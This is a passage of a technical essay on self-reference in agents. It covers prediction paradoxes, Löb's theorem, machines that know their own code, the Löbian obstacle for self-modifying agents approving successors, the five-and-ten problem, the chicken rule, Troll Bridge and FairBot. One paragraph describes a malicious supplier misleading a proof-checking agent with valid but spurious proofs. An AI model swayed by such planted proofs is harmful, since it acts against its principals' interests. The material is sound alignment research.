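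But the information can imply what someone will do even if the predictor can't work it out. Anyone can check that the texts of P and Defier together imply that Defier outputs 5, but P can't return that answer. Scriven's argument assumes that the predictor will deduce whatever the information implies, and that the person choosing can then deduce it too before the choice. If each does this by simulating the other, neither finishes. David Lewis and a co-author discussed the speed of calculation in a 1966 reply.

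Scriven rejected the definition of determinism as predictability in principle, but not determinism itself. He thought that exact laws might cover everything we do, apart from quantum effects, and that we could explain a choice afterwards.

Scriven also described an experiment to show that he could go against any announced prediction. Someone guesses at random whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have to announce left or right, and the chance that ten random guesses would all differ from its announcements is 1 in 1,024. Scriven called the ability to go against predictions "free will", in quotation marks, but Takács's circuit would pass the same test.

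### Does it help to be outside the world?

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the debate in 2010. As Takács recounts, they held that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the universe and the system being predicted receives the prediction and acts against it. A predictor outside the universe could work out which button the inside predictor will press and which bulb will light, because its calculation doesn't help cause either event. On this view, the paradox limits prediction from inside the universe but doesn't count against determinism.

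Victor Gijsbers disagrees about how much it matters that the predictor is outside. As Takács reports his argument, a device can defy even an outside predictor if it can run the predictor's algorithm, because it can then calculate the prediction itself without being told. Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof about the halting problem. He accepts that the laws of nature may be perfectly deterministic and denies only that knowing them would make everything predictable.

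The Defier with a deadline shows what is right in each view. Someone outside its world can run the universal machine on it for as long as necessary and get the correct answer, 10. Defier can run the same algorithm but can't finish it before its deadline. So the outside predictor succeeds because it has more time. Someone inside the same world with a faster computer could also succeed, as long as they didn't tell Defier the prediction. If Defier has no deadline, as in the case closest to Gijsbers's, running it from outside gives no answer either, but then Defier never acts, so there is no choice to predict.

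Rummens (2024), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replied to Gijsbers that undecidability is essential to some examples but isn't at the root of all of them. Syrakos gives a reason to think so. The halting problem sets no time limit, whereas the paradox concerns events at a known time. For example, the bulb lights at noon and the predictor has only two buttons to try, so we can see that both are wrong without using Turing's proof.

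Syrakos thinks the paradox shows only that we can't predict something while acting in a way that makes our prediction false. In one of his examples, you have to predict whether an empty square on a sheet of paper will be empty or filled in a few seconds, but you must fill it in to indicate "empty" and leave it alone to indicate "filled". Any object could serve as a counterpredictive device, given a suitable rule for indicating predictions. His explanation seems right for predictions that reach their subject. His separate claim that no machine can predict itself concerns complexity and speed, and it needs exceptions, such as the clock.

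### Does determinism contradict itself?

Takács argues by contradiction for a stronger conclusion, that "scientific determinism" is "internally self-contradictory". If a predictor inside the universe were right about every event, the circuit with the two bulbs would still produce an event that it predicted wrongly, so no such predictor exists.

This proof is valid if the predictor has to reveal its prediction, but how much it refutes depends on how determinism is defined. Takács defines scientific determinism as the view that deterministic laws govern events and that someone could, in principle, calculate every event exactly in advance. The proof contradicts only the second claim. Takács agrees that the combined view is much stronger than determinism alone, but argues that we should call the combined view "determinism", partly because quantum physicists defined their own view in opposition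 to full predictability.

Deterministic laws can allow counterpredictive devices without contradiction. A computer running the 83-character Defier is, in effect, a very small deterministic world. It contains a predictor, a revealed prediction and a program that does the opposite, and it prints `10 5` every time. If determinism contradicted itself, no such world could exist, even in theory. Ismael, Dorst and Syrakos all accept that a deterministic universe can contain such devices.

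A defender of the stronger doctrine could reply that predictability in principle doesn't require anyone to announce the prediction, since a silent observer can predict the bulb. Takács answers that a predictor can't hide its prediction from itself. Suppose Peter's computer calculates what he will decide, and he reads the result on the screen. Reading it changes his brain, so according to Takács the correct prediction is now different, and if he reads that one, it too goes out of date.

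But Peter might take the ten-dollar bill whether or not he reads the prediction, just as Chooser does if it always takes the ten. Reading the prediction would then change his brain without making the prediction of his choice wrong. Takács adds that Peter can always contradict the prediction, but it is false only if he does. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that Peter does the opposite of what he reads. Without it, the argument shows only what MacKay pointed out, that a calculation may go wrong if it leaves out the effect of its own result. Follower is a deterministic program that includes this effect and predicts itself correctly every time.

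### Predicting by deciding

One of Ismael's two explanations of the paradox is that nobody inside the universe could know enough to be Laplace's predictor. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events never fixes a later event unless we add that the list is complete, because an object missing from the list could always have changed the outcome. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, but what happens here in one minute can still depend on light that is now 18 million kilometres away, which nobody here can have seen yet. So determinism doesn't imply that there could be a perfect predictor inside the universe.

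This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's predictor could be one of us, but it doesn't explain the two bulbs. Light from 18 million kilometres away makes no difference to a simple circuit on a table. The predictor could know everything relevant to the circuit and still press the wrong button. Dorst raises this objection against a similar explanation, which relies on small errors of measurement. Syrakos also regards the limits of our knowledge as irrelevant to the paradox.

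Ismael's other explanation fits better. A prediction is an event in the world, so it can help cause what it predicts. She calls the results interference effects and gives the example of a screen that displays answers to questions. If the question is whether the answer about to appear on the screen is "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. But if the question is what answer is about to appear, any answer is right, so whoever gives it can choose the one whose effects they prefer.

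In her view, deciding is like answering that last question. An outsider may need a lot of calculation to predict which bill Chooser will take, but Chooser can settle the matter by deciding. People don't always do what they decide, so some decisions are better predictors of action than others. Ismael contrasts deciding to raise your hand in a second's time, which nearly always works, with deciding when to get up tomorrow, where following through depends on your willpower.

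An agent can predict its own next action, provided it does what it decides and doesn't set out to defy its own announcement. The prediction can't come before the decision, because if Chooser waited to find out what it would decide, it would never decide. The prediction also gives Chooser no reason to prefer either bill, since it would be correct whether Chooser decided to take the five or the ten. To choose well, Chooser has to work out what would follow from taking each bill and rely on that reasoning.

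## Can an agent know its own code and also know that its reasoning is sound?

Suppose Chooser searches for proofs of what each bill would bring. Whether it can also prove that everything it proves is true depends on how a formal theory can describe its own proofs.

### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which covers addition, multiplication and proof by induction on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Below, T is any theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list. T is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true.

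A proof is a text, so a number can encode it, and a program can check whether it is valid. Since arithmetic can describe what any program does, "T proves A" can be written as an arithmetic sentence, usually abbreviated □A. It means that some number encodes a proof of A from the axioms of T.

The diagonal lemma does for sentences what Kleene's recursion theorem does for programs. For any property θ that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence G such that T proves "G is true if and only if G's number has property θ".

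The proof resembles Kleene's. A formula with a gap, such as "x is even", also has a number. Let D(p) be the number of the sentence we get by writing p into the gap in formula number p. Computing D only requires editing text, so D is computable and can be expressed in T. Let q be the number of the formula "D(x) has property θ", and let G be the sentence "D(q) has property θ". We get G by writing q into the gap in formula q, so D(q) is G's own number. T proves this, so it also proves that G is equivalent to "G's number has property θ". The number D(q) corresponds to S(q, q) in Kleene's proof. Rudolf Carnap published a general version of the lemma in 1934, four years before Kleene published his theorem.

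Gödel had already used a special case in 1931, with a sentence G equivalent to "T doesn't prove G". If T proved G, a finite check would confirm the proof, so T would also prove □G. But T proves that G implies ¬□G, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which means G is true.

This is the main half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The other half, that T doesn't refute G either, needs a stronger assumption, which *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) distinguishes from consistency. It is enough to assume that T never proves that a program halts when the program actually runs forever. J. Barkley Rosser later found another sentence that T can neither prove nor refute, assuming only that T is consistent.

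By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory T can't prove the sentence "T doesn't prove 0 = 1", which expresses T's consistency.

### Löb's theorem

Consistency is less than Chooser wants, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Chooser would like to prove □A → A for every sentence A, meaning that if T proves A, then A is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed when T can do this:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

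The theorem relies on three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

Suppose that T proves □A → A. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that T proves that L is equivalent to □L → A. T then proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → A), by the first two facts, since L implies □L → A.
2. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 1 and the second fact.
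3. □L → □A, from line 2 and the third fact.
4. □L → A, from line 3 and the assumption that T proves □A → A.
5. L, because L is equivalent to line 4.
6. □L, from line 5 and the first fact.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent. T can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

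A proof system therefore can't prove that its own proofs of a sentence are reliable "except when it already knows the answer", as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates the practical consequence with a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory T. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude that A is provable in T (□A), but it can't conclude A. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

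The machine's programmer could let it act on □A ("A has a proof in T") as well as on A, but Weaver shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the machine may act if A(n) is true for every number n, and it has proved that every A(n) has a proof in T. It still can't conclude that every A(n) is true. For example, let A(n) be "n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1". T can prove that every A(n) has a proof. If n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1, a finite check confirms this. If n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then conclude that every A(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency.

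### Own code and own truthfulness

In Löb's theorem, □ describes a particular proof-finding program. An agent could also trust "whatever I know" without identifying itself with any program. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) studies agents that can refer both to particular programs and to their own knowledge.

His machines are programs that output sentences, and a machine "knows" the sentences it outputs. The sentences are about arithmetic and about the machine's own knowledge, with K(A) for "I know A". Each machine knows basic logic and PA, and knows whatever follows from things it knows. It is also factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. A machine may have two further kinds of self-knowledge:

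- It knows that its code is n if, for every sentence A, it knows "K(A) if and only if program n outputs A".
- It knows that it is factive if, for every sentence A, it knows "if K(A), then A".

To know its own code in this sense, a machine must have the text of that code, as a quine does, and also know that this text is the program that produces its knowledge.

William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no such machine can know both its own code and that its reasoning is sound. In Alexander's version of the proof, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "program n doesn't output G". A machine that knew both things could reason as follows: "My code is n, so I know G if and only if program n outputs G, which is true exactly when G is false. If G were false, I would know G, and everything I know is true, so G would be true. Therefore G is true."

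The machine knows every premise of this argument, so it also knows the conclusion, G. But then program n outputs G, which makes G false.

An outsider can use the same argument to conclude, without contradiction, that G is true and that the machine doesn't know it. The contradiction arises only when the machine itself has "everything I know is true" as a premise. Once a machine knows its code, it can replace "I know A" with "program n outputs A". Trusting itself then means trusting a proof system that it can describe, and Löb's theorem limits that kind of trust.

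### Knowing that you are some program

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know that everything it knows is true and also know that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Carlson's machine knows only "there is a program that is mine", not "there is a program that I know to be mine".

Some program produces the machine's knowledge, so another program, e, can search that output and halt on exactly those numbers x for which the machine knows "program x runs forever on input x". The machine can argue that if program e halted on input e, the machine would know that program e runs forever on e, and what it knows is true. So program e runs forever on e, and the machine doesn't know this.

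If the machine could work out the value of e, it would know what it has just shown it doesn't know. Without its code, it can only conclude that such a program exists. It can consistently know that there is some truth it doesn't know, because it can't identify which one.

Showing the machine a printout of its program wouldn't help. If the machine accepted "this is my code", it would know a sentence that the program in the printout never outputs. The printout would then describe only what the machine knew before, so the new belief would be false.

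Carlson's proof is hard. According to *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013), it uses sophisticated results about infinite ordinal numbers. The paper gives a more elementary proof of a weaker result. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difficulty to requiring the machine to know its own truthfulness. Without this requirement, a machine that knows its exact code is much easier to build.

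### Alexander's machine

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, builds one. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms, Σ(n). Leaving out some details about sentences with variables, it contains:

- the logical truths and the axioms of PA;
- axioms stating that the machine knows the logical truths, that it knows whatever follows from things it knows, and that if it knows A, it knows that it knows A;
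- for every sentence A, "K(A) if and only if program n outputs A";
- for every axiom in Σ(n), a further axiom stating that the machine knows it.

The axioms don't include "if K(A), then A".

A program can list everything that follows from Σ(n), and we can compute this program's text from n. Let f(n) be its index. For most values of n, programs n and f(n) are unrelated. If program n only prints zeros, for instance, the machine that lists the consequences of Σ(n) lists a false description of its own code.

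Alexander then applies Rogers's form of Kleene's theorem. Since f is total and computable, there is an n for which programs n and f(n) have the same output. This program n outputs exactly the sentences that follow from Σ(n). These include the axioms that identify the machine's own code as n, which are correct for this choice of n.

To show that the machine is factive, Alexander interprets K(A) as "A follows from Σ(n)" and checks that every axiom is true. The axioms of logic and arithmetic are true as usual. Anything that follows from consequences of Σ(n) is itself a consequence of Σ(n), as the axioms about knowledge require. If A follows from Σ(n), so does K(A), because Σ(n) contains K of each of its own axioms. The axioms about the machine's code are true by the choice of n. All the axioms are therefore true, as is everything that follows from them, so the machine never outputs a falsehood.

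We can conclude from this argument that the machine is factive, but by Reinhardt's theorem the machine can't know that it is. In this machine, K satisfies the three conditions that Löb's theorem needs, so the machine knows "if I know A, then A" only when it already knows A. It can't even know that it doesn't know 0 = 1. If Chooser worked like this, it could name the exact program that produces its beliefs, but it couldn't infer that a sentence is true from the fact that this program will output it.

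### What a truthful machine can cover

Alexander's machine makes no mistakes, but it misses some truths, including its own G. In *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, Cantone, Omodeo and Savino (2026) ask which classes of arithmetic sentences a truthful machine can cover completely. They use "recursive self-identification" to mean that a program outputs every true sentence in a class and nothing false. Despite the name, the machine doesn't have to know its own code.

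They prove that, for any class whose members a program can recognise, this is possible exactly when some program can list the true sentences in the class. The proof is short. If a truthful machine covers the class, we can filter its output to get the list, and if there is a list, the program that produces it is the machine we want. The interesting part is finding out which classes have such a list:

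| Form of sentence | Example | Can a truthful machine output every true one? |
|---|---|---|
| Some number passes a finite check | Program p halts | Yes, by searching for the number |
| Every number passes a finite check | Program p never halts | No, because a Gödel sentence has this form |
| For some x, every y passes a finite check | Program p runs forever on some input | No, because no program can list the true ones |

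Cantone and colleagues show that the "no" in the second row is equivalent to Gödel's first theorem for sound theories. More complicated forms of sentence do no better than the last two rows. A finite class of sentences is always possible, however hard the sentences are, because a program can contain a list of the true ones.

A machine may prove only true halting claims and still be unable to know that it does. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves every true sentence of the form "program p halts", because a record of the run is enough for a proof, and if PA is sound it proves no false ones. But PA can't prove that all the halting claims it proves are true. If it could, it could also prove that it doesn't prove "program q halts", where q is a program that plainly loops forever. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness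 theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

### Lucas, Penrose and the human mind

J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's first theorem shows the mind isn't a machine. He reasoned that for any machine that proves theorems, there is a Gödel sentence that the machine can't prove but that we can see is true. Roger Penrose later developed similar arguments.

The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that we can see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if T is consistent, and T can prove that too. To go further than T, we have to know that T is consistent, and Cheng notes that no program can decide this for every theory. Lucas would need to show that people can recognise the consistency of any machine that is supposed to match them.

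Reinhardt's theorem shows only that an idealised mind that draws every logical conclusion and knows that it makes no mistakes can't know of any particular program that it is that program. The mind could still be a program, and by Carlson's result it could even know that it is one. Alexander's machine shows that a mind could know exactly which program it is if it didn't also claim to know that it was free of error. Actual mathematicians make mistakes, so they have little reason to make that claim.

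Penrose's later argument uses a concept of truth that applies to sentences about truth. Cheng reports that the philosopher Peter Koellner formalised this argument in a consistent system and found that it fails there. The system can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind isn't a machine. Gödel thought his theorems established only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. Reinhardt proved this weaker claim under suitable axioms about knowledge and truth.

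### Approving a successor

An agent that can rewrite itself has to judge the reasoning of the program that will replace it. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic check can approve every good replacement and reject every bad one. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can have trouble approving even a successor that reasons just as it does.

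Their agent has a default action. Another part of the agent, which nobody fully trusts, can suggest a different action along with a proof in T that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise. If everything T proves is true, the agent can expect to do at least as well as it would by always taking the default.

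Suppose the agent is considering a switch to a successor with the same design. To justify the switch with the argument we have just used, it needs the premise that whatever the successor proves is true. The successor also uses T, so the agent would have to prove in T that T's proofs can be trusted, which is impossible by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

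Adding the premise to T as an axiom fails if it must also cover what the extended theory proves. The diagonal lemma lets us write a theory with axioms stating that whatever the theory itself proves is true, but by Löb's theorem, such a theory proves everything. In particular, it proves that every action is at least as good as the default, so the agent would accept any suggestion.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much trust with the "procrastination paradox". An agent wants somebody to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, the agent concludes that it can wait, and does. Every later self reasons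 the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't trust its later self like this. It can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites also prevents endless delay, so a good solution would have to permit those rewrites without bringing back the delay.

The paradox requires that there be no last chance to act. If the button stopped working after ten steps, the agent at step ten would know that waiting means failure and would press it. The agent at step nine could then rely on the agent at step ten, and so on back to the start. This chain of trust ends at step ten because that agent has no later agent to rely on.

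Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a further problem. Before it rewrites itself, it must prove that rewriting is better than carrying on as it is. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so by carrying on it might happen to approve the best possible policy. Because it can't rule this out, it can't prove that the rewrite is strictly better, according to Fallenstein and Soares.

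Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They expect formal logic to matter when an agent wants very high confidence about its successor's source code. An agent that settles for good evidence doesn't need the premise that Löb's theorem prevents it from using. It might still put off pressing the button, though. They mention a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs and runs into almost the same procrastination paradox.

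### What weaker forms of trust cost

The simplest way around the obstacle is for an agent to trust only theories weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is back at ZFC and can't justify another in this way. Alexander describes similar infinite families of machines. Each machine knows every machine's exact code, including its own, and knows that the machines below it in a certain order are factive. If the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals, the order can't contain an infinite descending sequence.

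Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted, but only on claims that something holds at every step, where a program can check each step. An agent can use this sequence to go on rewriting itself indefinitely. "The AI never destroys the world" can have the required form if the environment is computable, since a program can then check the claim up to any given time. "Somebody will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, so an agent can't use this kind of trust directly to justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares show how to express some goals in the required form, provided that later rewards count for less and less.

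Another approach is to weaken the theory until Gödel's second theorem no longer applies. Cheng describes theories by Dan Willard that prove their own consistency but can't prove that every number has a successor. We could also change what counts as a proof. Rosser's definition ignores a proof of A if there is a proof of "not A" with the same or a smaller code number. T can then prove that it has no proof of a contradiction in this sense, because it already has a proof that the contradiction is false and only needs to check the finitely many smaller code numbers. This doesn't rule out an ordinary proof of a contradiction, so it doesn't make an agent that acts on ordinary proofs any safer.

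A time limit defeated the program that contradicts its verifier, but a limit on the length of proofs only partly helps here. For a fixed sentence A and a fixed limit, T can prove "if A has a proof within the limit, then A" by checking every proof up to that length. This either finds a proof of A, which establishes A, or shows that there is none, which makes the conditional true. The search takes a huge amount of computation when the limit is large, and it doesn't give the agent one argument that covers all limits. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded form of Löb's theorem that applies to such a general argument. If T can prove in general, for all large enough limits, that a sentence about the limit is true whenever it has a proof within the limit, then for large limits the sentence already has such a proof.

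Weaver proposes replacing truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In his system, if A is true then A is assertible, and all the axioms are assertible. The system can prove, line by line, that each step in any of its proofs leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences. So it proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. If the machine with the assistant were allowed to act on assertible sentences, it could accept the assistant's report without checking the proof.

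The system can't consistently include the rule that assertible sentences are true. Let L be equivalent to "L isn't assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. The rule would then let it conclude that L isn't assertible. But that is what L states, so the system would contradict itself. For similar reasons, the system can't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. An agent can therefore safely act on the arithmetic sentences that the system proves assertible, but it still can't conclude that they are true.

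*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent if agents can form self-referential sentences, because they combine the conditions for Löb's theorem with strong assumptions about the agent's reliability. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the contradiction. Any replacement has to restrict either self-referential sentences or one of the principles used to derive Löb's theorem from them, even though these principles all seemed reasonable for an ideal reasoner.

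An agent could also give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a procedure that estimates how likely a mathematical claim is from the arguments it has seen, and revises the estimate as it sees more. If it learns that there is a good argument for a claim, it could raise its estimate before seeing the argument itself. For example, ZFC proves that every finite set of its axioms has a proof of consistency in ZFC. The procedure could count this as evidence, though not proof, that ZFC is consistent, and would have to lower its estimate if somebody found a contradiction. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid raising estimates in this way, though nobody has proved that such a procedure exists.

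## What happens when an agent proves theorems about its own choice?

Chooser has its own code and the code of its world, so it could search for proofs in the theory T about the outcome of taking each bill, then take the bill with the better proven outcome. *Embedded Agency* shows that this procedure, though it looks sensible, can make Chooser take the five.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose Chooser goes through every proof up to some very large length. If it finds proofs that the five brings more than the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be this sentence:

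If Chooser takes the five, it gets 5, and if Chooser takes the ten, it gets 0.

S looks false, so we would expect Chooser to find no proof of it and take the ten. But consider what would follow if there were a proof:

1. If T proves S, Chooser finds the proof and takes the five.
2. If Chooser takes the five, it gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true too, because Chooser doesn't take the ten, and in logic "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.
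3. So if T proves S, then S is true. T can prove this itself, since steps 1 and 2 rely only on the texts of Chooser and its world.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.
5. Chooser finds the proof and takes the five.

Chooser's search has a length limit, so a rigorous version of this argument uses the bounded form of Löb's theorem and needs the limit to be large enough. Searching longer therefore harms Chooser here, because with a very short search it would have found nothing and taken the ten.

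Chooser's description of the world is accurate, S is true, and T correctly proves that Chooser will take the five. Chooser's mistake is to read the second half of S as a forecast of what would happen if it took the ten. That half is true only because Chooser doesn't take the ten, and "if Chooser takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Chooser won't discover the mistake from experience, because it never takes the ten and so never sees what would happen.

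### The order of the search

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent built to look for one arbitrary statement isn't very interesting. *Embedded Agency* concedes part of this. Chooser is designed to take the $5 bill only if it finds a proof, but to take the $10 bill by default.

A fairer design looks for a provable payoff for each bill, keeps the first one it finds for each, and takes the bill with the higher payoff. T has honest proofs that the five brings 5 and the ten brings 10, and an agent that found both would take the ten. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows that it may still take the five, given two assumptions about the order in which it finds proofs:

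- It finds the proof that the five brings 5 before a proof of any other payoff for the five.
- If there is a proof of "if Chooser takes the ten, it gets 0", it finds that before a proof of any other payoff for the ten.

T must also be able to prove that the search has this order. Suppose T proves that Chooser takes the five. Then T proves that Chooser doesn't take the ten, and therefore that if it takes the ten, it gets 0. Chooser records 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and takes the five. So if T proves that Chooser takes the five, Chooser does take it, and by Löb's theorem T proves that Chooser takes the five.

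The agent can choose correctly if it tests possible payoffs in a different order. Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether T proves a given sentence, and has it test the payoffs one by one. Its choice then depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it tests first for each action. Suppose Chooser first tests a payoff of 5 for taking the five. It takes the five if it first tests a payoff of 0 for taking the ten, but takes the ten if it first tests a payoff of 10 for that action.

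Looking for the shortest proofs first also works in the simple problem, because the honest proofs are very short. *Embedded Agency* points out that this stops working if someone rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a far more complicated way. The honest proofs then get longer, but a spurious proof can bypass the complications and hardly grows.

Someone else could also choose which proofs Chooser sees. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. Under UDT (updateless decision theory), an agent chooses an action by considering what would follow if its algorithm produced that action. A malicious supplier can mislead this agent with a spurious proof even if every line is correct.

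Chooser could avoid the two-bill problem in a simple way: ignore the fact that it is Chooser, and prove that any program in its place would get 10 by taking the ten. This conditional isn't true merely because of what Chooser does, since some programs do take the ten. Benson-Tilsen notes this option but sets it aside, because the aim was to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. If the world contains a copy of Chooser, a theorem about any program in Chooser's place leaves out the fact that the copy will do whatever Chooser does.

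### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a different repair, known as the chicken rule. Before doing anything else, Chooser looks for a proof that it won't take a particular bill. If it finds one, it takes that bill. A proof that Chooser will take the five is also a proof that it won't take the ten, so Chooser would respond by taking the ten.

This rule blocks the argument above, which needed T to prove that if T proves Chooser takes the five, then Chooser takes the five. A proof in T that Chooser takes the five would now make Chooser take the ten instead (unless T is inconsistent), so the argument lacks the premise that Löb's theorem requires.

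*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011, shows that an agent with this rule also gets the right answer. Suppose T proved that taking the ten brings 0. T also proves, from the text of the world, that taking the ten brings 10, so T would prove that Chooser doesn't take it. Chooser would then take the ten, which would make that theorem false. So if T is sound, the only payoffs it proves are 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and Chooser takes the ten.

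The rule makes Chooser a counterpredictive program, but Chooser never actually has to act against a proof about its choice. A sound T can't prove which bill Chooser will take, however obvious the choice is to us.

The guarantee requires an oracle, because Chooser has to know when no proof exists, and no program can determine that in general. Benson-Tilsen also finds it unsatisfactory that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite itself.

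Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents that test payoffs one by one with an oracle, only one search strategy guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. The agent must test the best possible payoff first for every action. This has much the same effect as the chicken rule, because if T proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would assign that action the best possible payoff.

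An agent that searches in this optimistic order can still give bad advice about other programs. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always picks Low from the options High, Medium and Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. They ask the optimistic agent which option is best for this program. T proves that the program never picks Medium, so it also proves that if the program picks Medium, it gets 3. If the agent considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The chicken rule prevents this error when an agent reasons about itself, because it keeps the agent's own action unprovable, but it doesn't specify what a conditional about an action nobody takes should mean.

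### The troll under the bridge

The rule also fails on a problem designed to exploit it. In *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, giving the agent −10, only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, crossing counts as crossing for a bad reason if T is inconsistent.

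If T is consistent, as we believe, the bridge is safe. Suppose Chooser's first step is to look for a proof that it won't cross and, if there is one, to cross. Otherwise it crosses only if it can prove that crossing pays more than staying. Let B be "if Chooser crosses, it gets −10". T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves B, and Chooser crosses anyway.
2. Then either T proves that Chooser won't cross, or T proves that crossing pays more than staying. In the second case T has proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it again proves that Chooser won't cross.
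3. By the chicken rule, a proof that Chooser won't cross makes it cross. T can check this, so it also proves that Chooser crosses, and T is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and Chooser gets −10.

So if T proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves B, and Chooser stays where it is.

Staying is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that T is consistent. But Chooser's certainty that the bridge would blow up is troubling. *Troll Bridge* gives a version for an agent that uses probabilities and takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. That agent won't cross even if the explosion would lower its score by only a millionth of a point, because it treats the explosion as certain and doesn't weigh the risk.

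A commenter on the post defends Chooser's reasoning, arguing that Chooser would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so it is right to expect the worst. The reply compares this to a chess player who rejects a move because "I'd have to be mad to play that". The player hasn't yet looked at where the move leads, and may think it mad only because they never play it.

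*Embedded Agency* has a similar example without a troll. An agent nearly always turns left, and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent would do badly at everything else too. If this is why it turns left, it has learned nothing about the road on the right. So giving every action some probability doesn't guarantee that an agent's expectations about those actions are reasonable.

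Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which *Troll Bridge* considers much more common. The paper concludes that either we need a full account of what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take, or we have to accept that some problems of this kind are too hard.

### Cooperation by proof

In the five-and-ten problem, a proof makes its own conclusion true and costs Chooser five dollars. The same mechanism can be useful in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's source code. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues replace it with FairBot, which cooperates if T proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects.

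Take two FairBots whose texts differ. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The derivation, which builds on an unpublished proof by Slepnev, is short:

1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

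T proves every line, so it proves that both players cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and get 2 points each.

The argument shows that both players take whichever action requires a proof, which need not be cooperation. Suppose each player instead defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. If we let A and B stand for defection, the same four lines show that both players defect, even though this rule sounds more generous.

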